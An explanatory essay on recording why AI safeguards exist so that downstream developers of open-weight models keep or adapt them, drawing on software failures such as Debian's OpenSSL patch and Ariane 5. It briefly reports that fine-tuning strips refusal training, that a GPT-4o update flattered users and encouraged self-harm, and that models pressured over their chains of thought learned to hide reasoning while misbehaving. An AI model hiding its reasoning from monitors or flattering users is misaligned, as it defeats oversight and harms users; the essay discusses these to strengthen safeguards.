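# Documenting why AI safeguards exist so that downstream developers keep or adapt them

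## Safeguards and the developers who inherit them

An AI safeguard, which many authors call a "mitigation", is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI model or the program around it. For example, a developer might train a chatbot to decline requests for weapon recipes, or use software to scan a chat service's messages for abuse. Once a laboratory releases a model or a piece of code, anyone who builds on it can keep, change or remove the safeguards that came with it, so the people who design a safeguard often don't decide whether it stays.

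The original developer has the least control over whether safeguards are kept when a model is open-weight. Anyone can download, run and modify such a model's weights, which are the numbers, adjusted in training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stresses that nobody can recall weights after release, and that a developer who fixes a flaw cannot guarantee that users will adopt the fix. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same for copies of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b already on other people's machines, and that model was drawing over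 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written.

The upstream developer makes and releases the model or code. A downstream developer hosts it, packages it, builds a product on it or fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples). *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" more narrowly, for people who modify a model. The wider sense is more useful because a company can drop a safeguard without modifying the model.

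### From the laboratory to the application

The Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, lists four main kinds of participant in the chain: model providers, model adapters, hosting services and application developers. A copy of gpt-oss-120b might pass through all four.

The laboratory that trains a model adds the first safeguards. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered harmful material out of the training text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and then trained the model to refuse a wide range of requests. It also trained the model to give the system message priority over the developer's message, and the developer's message priority over the user's. A prompt format called harmony puts special markers around each message to show whose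 it is. OpenAI then published the weights, about 61 GiB, with example code, a licence and a usage policy.

A hosting company downloads the weights and rents out access to the running model. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything a user types, and may compress the weights to save memory. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer who hosts a model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model, but can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The hosting company, rather than OpenAI, can do these things with that copy if it builds the tools.

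A third company might take the same weights, train them further on clinical notes, and publish the result. This is a derivative model, one made from another by fine-tuning, compression, merging or a similar change. Its refusals may be weaker even though nobody meant to change them. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets degraded a model's safety training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the accident risks of open weights. Fine-tuning can also strengthen safeguards. OpenAI points out that developers can train the gpt-oss models to resist the jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) that they run into.

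The last developer in the chain is an application developer, who rents the clinical derivative from a host and puts it inside a product. They write the developer message, decide which tools the model can call and which parts of its output reach the screen, and may or may not give users a way to report bad answers. OpenAI will probably never learn that the product exists.

In real chains, steps can repeat or run in parallel, and one company can hold several places. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the start-up Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training its own model, Inkling. It put Inkling's full weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and offered fine-tuning on its own platform. There are also many links. Williams and colleagues put the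 number of models on Hugging Face at over 900,000 in early 2025, and many of them appear to be modified versions of earlier ones.

### How safeguards travel

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts safeguards mainly by whether they limit a model's capabilities, shape its behaviour, detect misuse or control access. For someone who has downloaded a copy of a model, it matters more where each safeguard is located.

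| Where it sits | Examples | What a downloader gets | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Filtered training data, refusal training | The safeguard itself, wanted or not | Further training, compression, merging, direct editing |
| In files beside the weights | System prompt, prompt format, safe loading settings | A copy that anyone can edit | Someone edits the file or never uses it |
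| Around the hosted model | External classifiers, usage monitoring, account bans | Nothing, unless someone rebuilds it | The download leaves it behind |

Safeguards in a model's weights differ considerably in how well they resist removal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) describes joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford in which filtering the training data was over ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training. But filtering can fail. Casper and colleagues mention a filtered model that could still answer questions about biological threats when its prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer, and a test in which one form of filtering proved ineffective on gpt-oss. Refusal training is easier to remove. They report that a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning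 can undo it, and that even more resistant versions have lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. In its own tests, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, to find out how much an attacker could gain.

Developers can easily lose a safeguard stored in a file without noticing. How gpt-oss ranks instructions depends partly on its weights and partly on the harmony format. OpenAI trained the model to respond to the format's markers, but the host's software has to write them. A host that pasted all the messages into one unmarked block would presumably lose much of the ranking but keep ordinary refusals, so a quick test might not reveal the problem. OpenAI also found both gpt-oss models generally worse than its o4-mini at following system messages when users try to override them, so a system prompt copied from a product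 built on o4-mini would probably give less protection. A loading setting can stop the program that opens a model file from running any code packed inside it, and a developer can turn that setting off by changing one word.

Newcomers are more likely to assume they have the protections around a hosted model than any others. In the model card, OpenAI tells developers and enterprises that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections in its own products. For this purpose, it later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that judge content against a policy the developer writes. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI leaves developers to decide whether and how to use the results. The UK AI Security Institute considers such add-ons trivial to disable but still useful, because they guard against accidents and unsophisticated abusers and give downstream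 developers something to build into products.

If a developer does nothing, some safeguards stay in place and others are missing. For example, a developer who downloads gpt-oss-120b and changes nothing keeps its refusal training but has no monitoring.

### What a reason consists of

Reasoning models such as gpt-oss write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI advises developers to filter, moderate or summarise this text before showing it to users. This step will serve as a small example of a safeguard with a reason behind it.

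The **rationale** of a safeguard is its purpose, the threat it addresses, and why its designers chose it over other measures. OpenAI gives most of this for the filter. Its earlier research had found that models under direct pressure to avoid "bad thoughts" in their chains of thought could learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving. OpenAI therefore put no such pressure on gpt-oss, hoping that developers would be able to monitor the chain of thought for signs of misbehavior. As a result, the chain of thought may contain invented content or language that doesn't meet OpenAI's safety policies, so someone has to filter it before users see it.

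A **threat model** describes who or what could cause harm, with what access and effort, and what needs protection. The Frontier Model Forum treats it as the basis for choosing safeguards, since a developer who knows what attackers can do can see which measures they might get around. In the filter's threat model, harm can occur without an attacker, when a user asks an ordinary question and the application prints everything the model produces.

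A **failure mode** is a known way in which a safeguard misses harm or blocks something harmless. A summariser might copy a false medical claim from the chain of thought into the summary, or cut the one step a student needed to check a proof. Refusal training can also block something harmless, as when a model declines a harmless request, which is called a false refusal.

Suppose a developer receives the instruction "Do not show the chain of thought" without the rationale. The developer might take it as advice about tidiness and fine-tune the model until its chain of thought reads cleanly and no longer needs a filter. OpenAI's findings suggest that this could teach the model to hide what a monitor needs to see. A developer who knew the reason would filter the display instead of changing the training. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that knowing the reason for an instruction can help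 developers tell which changes are safe.

Developers record the reasons for safeguards in several places. A system card is a long report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards at release. A model card is a page that describes a model, usually kept in its repository. OpenAI chose this label for its gpt-oss document because other people would build the systems around the models and make their own safety decisions. Release notes list what changed between versions. A security advisory is a public notice that a product has a flaw, saying which versions are affected and what to do. The records closest to the safeguard are code comments, which are remarks beside a line of code, and commit messages, which are short notes programmers attach to each change they save. A developer wondering about a single setting may have to look in all of these. A safeguard record would put the answer in one place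 by describing what one safeguard does, its rationale, its limits and how to test it.

### Keeping, adapting and removing

A downstream developer can keep an inherited safeguard as it is, adapt it or remove it, and any of the three can be right. A homework application for children might keep every refusal. A poison-control service that has trouble with false refusals might adapt the system prompt so that the model discusses lethal doses with clinicians. A team that studies attacks might remove the refusals altogether on a machine with no outside connection. No published study appears to test directly whether a written account of an AI safeguard's purpose, the threat it addresses and its known failures leads developers to make better choices among these options. The nearest evidence comes from accidents in ordinary software, experiments with programmers and surveys of model documentation,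 and applying it to AI safeguards requires inference.

Explaining why a safeguard exists can only help with developers who would act differently if they understood it. The Partnership on AI distinguishes reckless use, which stems from misguided or uninformed actions, from misuse, which is intentional and includes stripping the guardrails from an open model. Uninformed changes are probably common. Williams and colleagues observe that downstream developers may have only partial knowledge of how the upstream developer built a model, and can degrade its safeguards without knowing it. Intentional removal is certainly common. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Those people knew what refusals were for, so an explanation would not have stopped them, and a detailed account of the failure modes might have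 helped them disable the safeguards faster.

Nobody seems to have counted how many removals are of each kind, so it is hard to say how much even a perfect explanation would help. Bengio and colleagues think many users lack the skill or incentive to strip safeguards from an open-weight model, though they worry about the highly motivated few. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of concrete harm by downstream developers "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because harms are difficult to trace back to a modification.

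The two kinds also overlap. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and release the result, which ordinary users then download without modifying anything. Some of those users want a model without safeguards. Others may have picked it for its speed or price, and they lack a safeguard only because they don't know it is gone. They could learn this from a note published with the derivative, but the people best placed to write that note are the ones who removed the safeguard.

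## Cases in which a safeguard was lost or misapplied

Programmers inherited one another's safeguards long before anyone released an AI model, and investigators have examined some of the resulting failures closely. A Debian maintainer removed a line of code that kept encryption keys unpredictable. The Ariane 5 programme reused a guidance unit in which one number lacked a protection that others had. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter, but its developers had not explained what it covered. Most websites that adopted Content Security Policy, a browser protection, set it up in ways that protected very little. These four cases concern what happened downstream. The original developer can also remove a safeguard, as Meta did when it dropped the default system prompt it had published with its Llama 2 models.

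### Two identical lines in OpenSSL

OpenSSL is an encryption library that many programs use to make keys and secure connections. A key is only useful if nobody can guess it, so OpenSSL needs random numbers, which computers are bad at producing. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) describes the usual solution. The program collects a large amount of mostly predictable data, such as the time between signals from the computer's devices, in an entropy pool (entropy is a measure of unpredictability). A mathematical function then condenses the pool into a smaller amount of data that nobody can predict. The function can't create unpredictability, so this only works if the pool contains some unpredictable data.

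The instruction `MD_Update(&m,buf,j);` appeared in two functions of the same OpenSSL file. In both, it mixed the contents of a buffer, a stretch of memory set aside for data, into OpenSSL's randomness pool. The copy in the function for adding randomness was essential, because it put fresh random data from the operating system into the pool when a program supplied it. OpenSSL could do without the other copy, which was in the function that gives random numbers out. A program passes that function a buffer to fill, and OpenSSL first mixed in whatever the buffer already held, on the theory that this couldn't hurt and might help. Cox calls this theoretically defensible but mostly "voodoo and wishful thinking".

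Reading memory before anything has been stored in it is usually a mistake, and debugging tools such as Purify and Valgrind report it. OpenSSL's developers had seen such reports, so they put the dispensable line behind a switch named PURIFY, which leaves the line out of debugging builds, and added the comment "purify complains". The comment recorded the symptom but not what the line was for or why OpenSSL could do without it. The essential line had no comment. Edge (2008), in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*, concludes that OpenSSL's developers evidently knew both functions might receive uninitialised buffers, but left this undocumented "for others to trip over later".

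Debian is a free operating system whose maintainers package other people's software, often with small changes of their own. In April 2006 a user filed a report with Debian, *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006), about warnings from Valgrind. Cox thinks the user's suggested fix was correct. But the maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, had seen the same warnings in other contexts and reasoned that the fault must lie in the code those contexts shared. On 1 May Roeckx wrote to the openssl-dev mailing list, pasted in the two lines, and asked what people thought of removing them. He admitted that he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG", the random number generator.

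Two people gave substantive answers. One, writing from an openssl.org address, thought that the leftover data contributed "not much" entropy and favoured removing the lines if it helped with debugging. The other reported that building OpenSSL with the PURIFY switch had stopped the warnings, and agreed that leaving out the uninitialised memory helped. Roeckx then disabled both lines. Cox reads both answers as permission, but accepted, after a reader objected, that the first might have meant only a temporary change for debugging. Debian marked the report as fixed on 14 May. Cox dates the broken generator to September 2006, and almost two years passed before anyone noticed it.

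Without the essential line, OpenSSL kept adding to its estimate of how much randomness it had received but mixed none of it in, so the check that should have stopped it from drawing on an empty pool was useless. The only input left that was even slightly unpredictable was the process ID, which OpenSSL mixed in separately. This is a number that the operating system gives to each running program. *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux* (2008) gives the default maximum process ID on Linux as 32,768. As a result, the standard tool for making SSH keys, which people use to log in to remote computers, could produce only 32,767 different keys of any given type and size. The keys also depended on the machine's architecture, and Heninger (2017), in *Random number generation done wrong*, counts 294,912 possible keys per key size across all architectures. An attacker could easily generate all of them in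 advance.

The process ID also helped to hide the fault. Without it, every key would have been the same, and Cox expects that somebody would have noticed much sooner. Cox also could not think of a plausible test that would have caught the problem, because the numbers from any single run still looked perfectly random, even though another person's computer had a good chance of producing the same ones.

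The damage spread well beyond Debian. Edge lists the affected keys as including those for remote login, private networks, internet address records and web certificates. People had also copied their weak login keys to computers that had never run Debian, which exposed those computers. Debian suspended key-based logins on its own machines and reset every password. *When Private Keys are Public*, by Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, reports that daily scans of over 50,000 web servers found 751 with vulnerable certificates. Of the servers that were vulnerable four days after the announcement, 30% were still vulnerable almost six months later. Heninger cites a 2013 survey that found weak Debian keys on 31,111 SSH hosts, or 0.34% of those using the common RSA type. In 2024, *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* reported that many domains were still signing email with keys from the same small set.

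A better comment would probably have prevented this. The best evidence is Roeckx's message to openssl-dev, in which he pasted the dispensable line along with its comment, "purify complains". If the essential line had carried a comment such as "all outside randomness enters the pool here", Roeckx would presumably have pasted that too, and the people answering would have seen the reason for the line even without opening the file.

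Cox mainly blames clever, badly organised code and a careless exchange of emails. Because the same operation appeared in two functions, a developer who knew that one copy was expendable could easily assume that the other was too. Roeckx did not name the functions in his email, and the people at OpenSSL answered "probably without actually looking at the code". Cox recommends a proper code review, in which someone at OpenSSL compares the file before and after the change. *The actual change* (Hudson, 2008) supports the need to see a change in the context of the whole file. Hudson had handled vulnerability reports for security products and already knew that the patch had caused a disaster, but missed the difference between the two lines on first reading and saw it only with the whole file open.

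In *The perils of security tools* (2008), Laurie, a member of the OpenSSL team, argued that Debian should have sent its change upstream, where the team would have laughed and then explained why it was a terrible idea. Laurie's maxim, "never fix a bug you don't understand", is good advice, but Roeckx had tried to follow it and still misunderstood the bug. Edge reported in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (2008) that Laurie also considered the openssl-dev mailing list the wrong place to ask. But OpenSSL's website described the list as the place to discuss the library's development, and the address Laurie recommended appeared nowhere in the documentation. Edge agrees with Laurie that a patch would have attracted more attention than a question did.

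OpenSSL improved its comments after the Debian disaster, but at first overdid it. In a copy of the code in Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, the essential line has a new comment with an order in capitals not to remove it and the reason, that removal would produce very bad randomness. But Richard Levitte, who wrote the comment, had put the same order on the dispensable line. Two years later Maniscalco (2010), in *PURIFY flag in md_rand.c and a strongly worded comment*, asked whether OpenSSL was still secure when built with the PURIFY switch, since the switch removed that line despite the order. One person on the mailing list replied with a warning about the Debian disaster, which had been caused by removing the other line. Another was confident that the switch was safe. Levitte explained that people had blamed both removals at the time. He admitted that he hadn't analysed the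 code much and thought it quite possible that the line could go, but said he didn't dare remove it.

A core developer, Stephen Henson, didn't dare touch the line either, but he rewrote the comment to explain that the line was a small source of entropy and might set off warnings. The new text appears in a patch that Debian (2010) applied that December, which disables only the dispensable line. The clearer comment can't be credited for this, because Debian already knew which line was dispensable. A reader of Edge's article had noted in May 2008 that Debian left that line disabled when it repaired the package. The episode does suggest that a warning without a correct reason can make developers afraid to change something they could safely change.

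### An unprotected number on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, both running practically the same software as the units on the older Ariane 4.

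The software sometimes had to convert a floating-point number, a format that can hold very large values, into an integer with a fixed upper limit. A value above the limit caused an error, which stopped the computer unless the programmers had added code to handle it. The extra code used processing time, and the designers had set a maximum workload of 80% for the computer. They analysed which conversions could fail, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of those three was the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity.

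The board found that four of the conversions were protected in the code, but it found no explanation there for leaving the other three unprotected. Project partners at several contractual levels had made that decision together and had a reason for it, but the assumption behind it was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review" by the mass of documents that any industrial project produces. An engineer reading the code would have seen that some conversions were protected and others were not, but could not have told whether the omissions were deliberate.

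The partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the unit. On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias could not reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of flight, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. The unit did not need the calculation after lift-off. It was part of the routine that aligns the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running after lift-off so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature. The programme kept it for commonality, and the board presumed this was because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

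At 36.7 seconds the standby computer stopped. About 0.05 seconds later the active one, running the same software, stopped for the same reason. It sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The nozzles swung to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

Stopping the computer was itself a safeguard. The specification required the processor to shut down after any error because the Ariane programme treated failures as random hardware faults, for which switching to a working backup is sensible. But both computers had the same design error, so the safeguard shut down two machines that had nothing physically wrong with them. The threat model behind the shutdown was too narrow, which was a separate problem from the missing note about the conversions.

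A code comment recording the original reasoning might not have saved the flight, because the next engineer would have read that the variable had a large margin of safety and been reassured. A useful comment would have specified that the margin held for Ariane 4's trajectory. The board came close to saying this when it noted that the unit's specification did not list the operating restrictions arising from how it was built, and that listing them would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. It wanted such declarations to be mandatory for every mission-critical device. It also recommended giving justification documents "the same attention as code" and asking reviewers from outside the project to judge the substance of the arguments instead of checking that somebody had done the verification.

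But the board found that the programme could also have caught the error through testing. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed it. The programme had once planned to include the real units in its full simulations, but dropped the idea in 1992. Either measure could have worked without anyone reading a justification, so the accident supports testing inherited parts under new conditions at least as strongly as it supports documenting them.

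### Stable Diffusion's image filter

Stability AI publicly released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions, in August 2022. The software for running it included a safety filter that checked each finished image and replaced any that seemed explicit with a black image. The developers published no description of how the filter worked, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked it out from the code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. The filter used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. It compared the image's list with the lists for 17 fixed concepts and blocked the image if it was too similar to any of them. The filter became stricter if the image resembled one of three further "special care" concepts.

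The code contained the numbers for these concepts but not the words, so a developer reading it couldn't tell what the filter was meant to detect. When someone asked the developers what the concepts were, they didn't mention that a plain list existed in a repository belonging to LAION, the organisation that supplied the training images. Rando and colleagues learned of that list only after publishing their own reconstruction, and nothing in the repository explained how Stable Diffusion used it. The code did have one helpful comment, quoted in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022), which explains that raising a certain value strengthens the filter but also blocks more harmless images.

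All 17 concepts concerned nudity and sexual content, and the three special ones were depictions of children. The filter did not check for violence or gore. The model card, as Boykis quotes it, lists "representations of egregious violence and gore" as misuse, alongside sexual content shown to people who haven't agreed to see it. A developer who read the card and then found something called a "safety filter" in the software could reasonably have concluded that it enforced the card's rules.

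It isn't clear how many application developers made this mistake, and Rando and colleagues do not trace any injury to it. They note that the model's users ranged from children to professional artists, and argue that the lack of documentation kept application developers from assessing the risks and adding stronger filters where needed. It was easier to observe the filter blocking harmless images. Boykis got a black square instead of a picture of dolphins and could only guess why. In a small test by Rando and colleagues, the filter blocked 8 of 15 images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. Without an explanation of the filter's purpose, a developer who sees false alarms like these has little basis for deciding whether to tolerate them.

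A better record would have taken little effort in this case. The seven words "Checks for nudity and sexual content only" would have corrected the assumption about violence for anyone who read them. The team told Rando and colleagues that it had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit material. Rando and colleagues accepted the point but thought the disadvantages of hiding the concepts outweighed it. It is also a reason to leave out the list of words, but not the category. Application developers who knew about the gap would still have needed to find or build a violence filter, and some would surely have shipped without one.

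Some later releases have made coverage more explicit, at least for text. Developers who use gpt-oss-safeguard write the policy themselves, so they can see which subjects it includes. The policy may still have gaps, but they are no longer hidden in a list of numbers. A notice about needing extra safeguards, like the one in the gpt-oss model card, would also have helped users of the 2022 filter.

### Content Security Policy on the web

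Some safeguards are misapplied for reasons other than poor documentation. In cross-site scripting, an attacker inserts a script into a web page, and visitors' browsers run it as if it belonged to the site. Website developers are supposed to prevent this by handling users' input safely, and Content Security Policy (CSP) is a backstop for when they fail to. The site sends the browser a policy that lists where scripts may come from, and the browser refuses to run scripts from anywhere else.

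Content Security Policy (CSP) had a public standard with a stated purpose. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) takes its threat model from that standard. The threat model covers cross-site scripting, hidden frames that trick people into clicking, and content loaded over insecure connections. The keyword that allows scripts written directly into a site's pages even has a warning in its name, "unsafe-inline". Used by itself, it removes the protection against cross-site scripting, because an attacker's injected script will run along with the site's own.

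The four researchers, all at Google, wanted to know how website developers used CSP in practice. They searched a Google index of the web that covered about 106 billion addresses on a billion hostnames, all visited within roughly 20 days. Only 0.16% of the hostnames had a policy. About a million of those hostnames belonged to five e-commerce applications that used a handful of policies between them, so the researchers counted each distinct policy once. That left 26,011 policies, which they checked automatically for known weaknesses.

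They found that 94.72% of the policies gave no protection against cross-site scripting. Some of these were only in a trial mode that reports problems without blocking anything, and others had a different purpose. But among the 22,425 policies that were in force and did restrict scripts, the share was almost the same, 94.68%. Most of these failures came from using "unsafe-inline" without the one-time codes that can make it safe, which 87.63% of this group did. Of the 2,437 policies that avoided the obviously unsafe settings, 51.05% still failed, mostly because they trusted a domain that hosted something an attacker could misuse. Of the hostnames using CSP, 99.34% got no benefit against cross-site scripting.

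The study counted weak policies but did not measure how many sites suffered an attack as a result. CSP is a backstop, so a useless policy does no direct harm until the main defence fails. It could make developers less careful about that defence, but the study has no data on this.

More explanation would probably have done little to reduce the use of "unsafe-inline", because developers who add it to a security policy can see from its name that it is unsafe. Weichselbaum and colleagues suggest that many sites would have to rewrite large parts of their code to work without it, and that some may have been partway through doing so. If that is right, many of these developers understood the safeguard well enough but found the strict version too much work. An AI developer who weakens an inherited filter because the full-strength one breaks their product is in a similar position, and an easier way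 to comply would help them more than a better explanation of the threat.

Documentation is more promising for the trusted domains, because a developer who adds a domain for one harmless script may not know that another file there defeats the whole policy. But the median policy trusted 12 hosts, many of them presumably run by other people who could change the contents at any time, so even a careful record of which ones were safe would soon have gone out of date. The researchers concluded that keeping a safe list was infeasible for a complex application. They proposed instead that a site mark its own scripts with a one-time code and that the browser run only those. Google's Chromium browser already supported the feature they were promoting, which is a reason for some caution about their proposal but doesn't alter the counts. The figures are from 2016 and can't be taken to describe the web today.

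### The limits of the cases

All of these cases were included because something went wrong. People don't usually publish a post-mortem when a maintainer reads a comment and leaves the line alone, or when nobody touches an unexplained line. The cases therefore can't show how often missing explanations lead to lost safeguards, or how often good explanations prevent the loss. The CSP study does provide a rate, but it is the rate of weak policies from any cause.

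Hindsight is another problem, because after almost any accident an investigator can think of a sentence that would have prevented it if someone had written it down and someone else had read it. Separating the effect of that sentence from that of a good test or a proper review requires an experiment.

| Case | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Debian and OpenSSL | A developer can ask upstream about a safeguard, get bad advice and remove it in good faith. A warning on the wrong line can deter safe changes. | That a comment alone would have prevented the removal, since unclear code and careless review also contributed |
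| Ariane 5 | Partners can agree on a reason and still leave it where reviewers won't find it. A reason can stop being true when the conditions change. | That writing the original reasoning in the code would have helped, since it was wrong for the new rocket |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | Developers of a real AI safeguard left out what it covered, and its name and model card invited a wrong guess. | How many application developers guessed wrong, or whether anyone came to harm |
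| Content Security Policy | Most developers who adopted a publicly documented safeguard used it in a form that gave no real protection. | Whether they misunderstood it or found the strict form too costly |

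## What experiments show about written reasons

Researchers have given the reasons behind a design to some people but not others, warned programmers about insecure code as they wrote it, and varied the risk information developers saw when choosing an AI model. There are fewer such studies than you might expect, given how common the advice to document reasons is. *Design rationale* (2008) notes that after more than 30 years of research on recording design reasons, many projects, perhaps most, had received little or no empirical evaluation. None of the experiments below measured whether a developer kept an AI safeguard.

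### Changing a design with and without its reasons

The experiment closest to a downstream developer's situation took place at the University of Rome "Tor Vergata". In *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making*, Falessi, Cantone and Becker (2006) gave fifty master's students a fictional project, a hospital management system entering its second round of development. The requirements had changed since the first round, and the original designers had left and could not answer questions. Each student had to reconsider two of the designers' decisions, such as which authentication mechanism a component should use. The student saw only the designers' choice for one decision, but saw both the choice and the reasons behind it for the other.

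The reasons came in a fixed format. It gave each objective a score for its importance and each available option a score for how well it met that objective. The format borrows from a method that calculates the benefit of an option like this:

benefit of an option = sum, over all objectives, of (importance of the objective × how well the option meets it)

Someone who inherits such a document can handle a new requirement by changing an importance score and checking whether a different option now has the highest total. For instance, if battery life became more important to the hospital than speed, the reader could raise the score for battery life, lower the one for speed and recalculate the totals.

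After Falessi and colleagues excluded eight students who had rounded off their recorded times, 36 of the remaining 42 (86%) made the correct individual decision with the reasons, and 27 (64%) did so without them. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the reasons had no effect. The reasons had no clear effect on speed. Students averaged 11 minutes with them and 10 without. For one of the ten decisions in the experiment, nobody found the right answer without the reasons.

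The students then met in teams of five and settled their decisions together, five at a time. Six of nine teams with reasons were correct (67%), compared with one of nine without (11%). Much of that gap probably comes from errors compounding across the five decisions. The paper describes a team decision as a bundle of five single ones. If a bundle counted as correct only when all five parts were, people who are right 64% of the time would get a whole bundle right about 11% of the time (0.64⁵ ≈ 0.11), which matches the result for teams without reasons. The same calculation for 86% gives 47%, and the teams with reasons beat that by about two teams. The individual figures are therefore a better guide to the effect of the reasons. Compounding still matters in practice, because a developer who inherits five safeguards and judges each one fairly well can easily get one of them wrong.

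The experiment has several weaknesses. Falessi and colleagues counted the most popular option as correct, and judged it the most useful in every case. But scores in a document push readers towards the same answer, so agreement is a lenient test of correctness. The students had eleven hours of training, much of it practice with the format, and were given the document rather than having to find it. The experiment also compared the document only with giving no reasons, so it can't show whether a two-line comment would have worked as well as a scoring table.

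It is also unclear whether students can stand in for professionals, as Falessi, Ali Babar and colleagues (2010) concede in a later review of their own methods, *Applying Empirical Software Engineering to Software Architecture*. Software architects are usually senior, and studies of pair programming have given different results for students and professionals. It is hard to guess how testing professionals would change the result. They might reconstruct the missing reasons from experience and gain less from reading them, or they might make better use of what they read.

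Falessi and colleagues knew of only one earlier laboratory experiment that measured performance, by Bratthall and colleagues, and its results were more mixed. Seventeen people from industry and universities worked out what they would have to alter to make realistic changes to two complex embedded systems, some of them with a document explaining why the system was built as it was. For one system, people with the document were significantly faster and more often correct. For the other, the results were inconclusive. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, so the second result is weak evidence against written reasons. Somebody wrote the document after the system was built, as an upstream developer would have to do for the many safeguards already released without an explanation.

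### Which reasons people look for

Falessi, Briand and colleagues, in *The value of design rationale information*, say that documenting design rationale in full is too onerous for systematic use in industry because it takes too much work to write, maintain or read. They therefore investigated whether designers could leave some of it out. In an experiment and a replication, they found that the value of an item depends on its type and the reader's task. The same probably holds for safeguards. A developer who wants to relax a filter for clinicians needs to know which users it was meant to protect, while a developer dealing with complaints about false refusals needs the list of known failures.

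A study by Karsenty in 1996 gives a rough idea of how much a set of recorded reasons can leave out. Sutcliffe and Ryan, in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, report that Karsenty gave designers documents explaining an earlier design and noted the questions they asked when reusing it. The designers found answers to 41% of their questions in the documents. (Sutcliffe and Ryan describe the project as mechanical engineering, whereas Falessi and colleagues call it software.)

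The kinds of questions the documents left unanswered matter more than the 41% figure. The documents helped when designers asked why something was done or what the alternatives were, but fell short when designers asked about the properties of interfaces or how the product carried out its functions. The designers wanted an ordinary description of how the product worked as well as the reasons behind it. An account of a safeguard that contained only its purpose and threat model would presumably leave the same kind of gap. The study did not compare designers who had the documents with designers who didn't, so it can't show whether the answers improved anyone's design.

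Sutcliffe and Ryan's own study of the people who have to write the reasons down is more discouraging. They taught about twelve software designers from one company a notation for recording questions, options and criteria, then gave them fifteen minutes to plan a safety device for a gas jet. The designers spent 31% of their discussion on the notation itself, often arguing about whether something was an option or a criterion. Eight months later, none of those who replied had used it again. Most said they had had no opportunity because they mainly worked on new versions of existing software. That is odd, because a record of reasons should be most useful when changing old software. But the training lasted only twenty minutes and no manager had asked anyone to continue, so the result mostly shows that people don't adopt a fiddly method unprompted.

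Falessi and colleagues found that students took an average of 17 minutes to document a decision from scratch and three minutes to update it after a change. If professionals could document a safeguard as quickly, it would add very little to the time needed to build it. But the students were doing a training exercise and had all the material in front of them. A developer reconstructing a two-year-old decision from old messages would need longer.

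When nobody has written a full account of why code was changed, readers have to piece one together. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) traced the reasons for 63 changes in five open-source Java projects. Commit messages usually gave the goal of a change, but the need behind it and the rejected alternatives were more often in bug reports and discussions. One commit message read "Dropping ALPN support", referring to a feature for negotiating secure connections. The project dropped the feature because it could crash programs on one version of Android, but that explanation was in two bug reports and a note elsewhere in the code.

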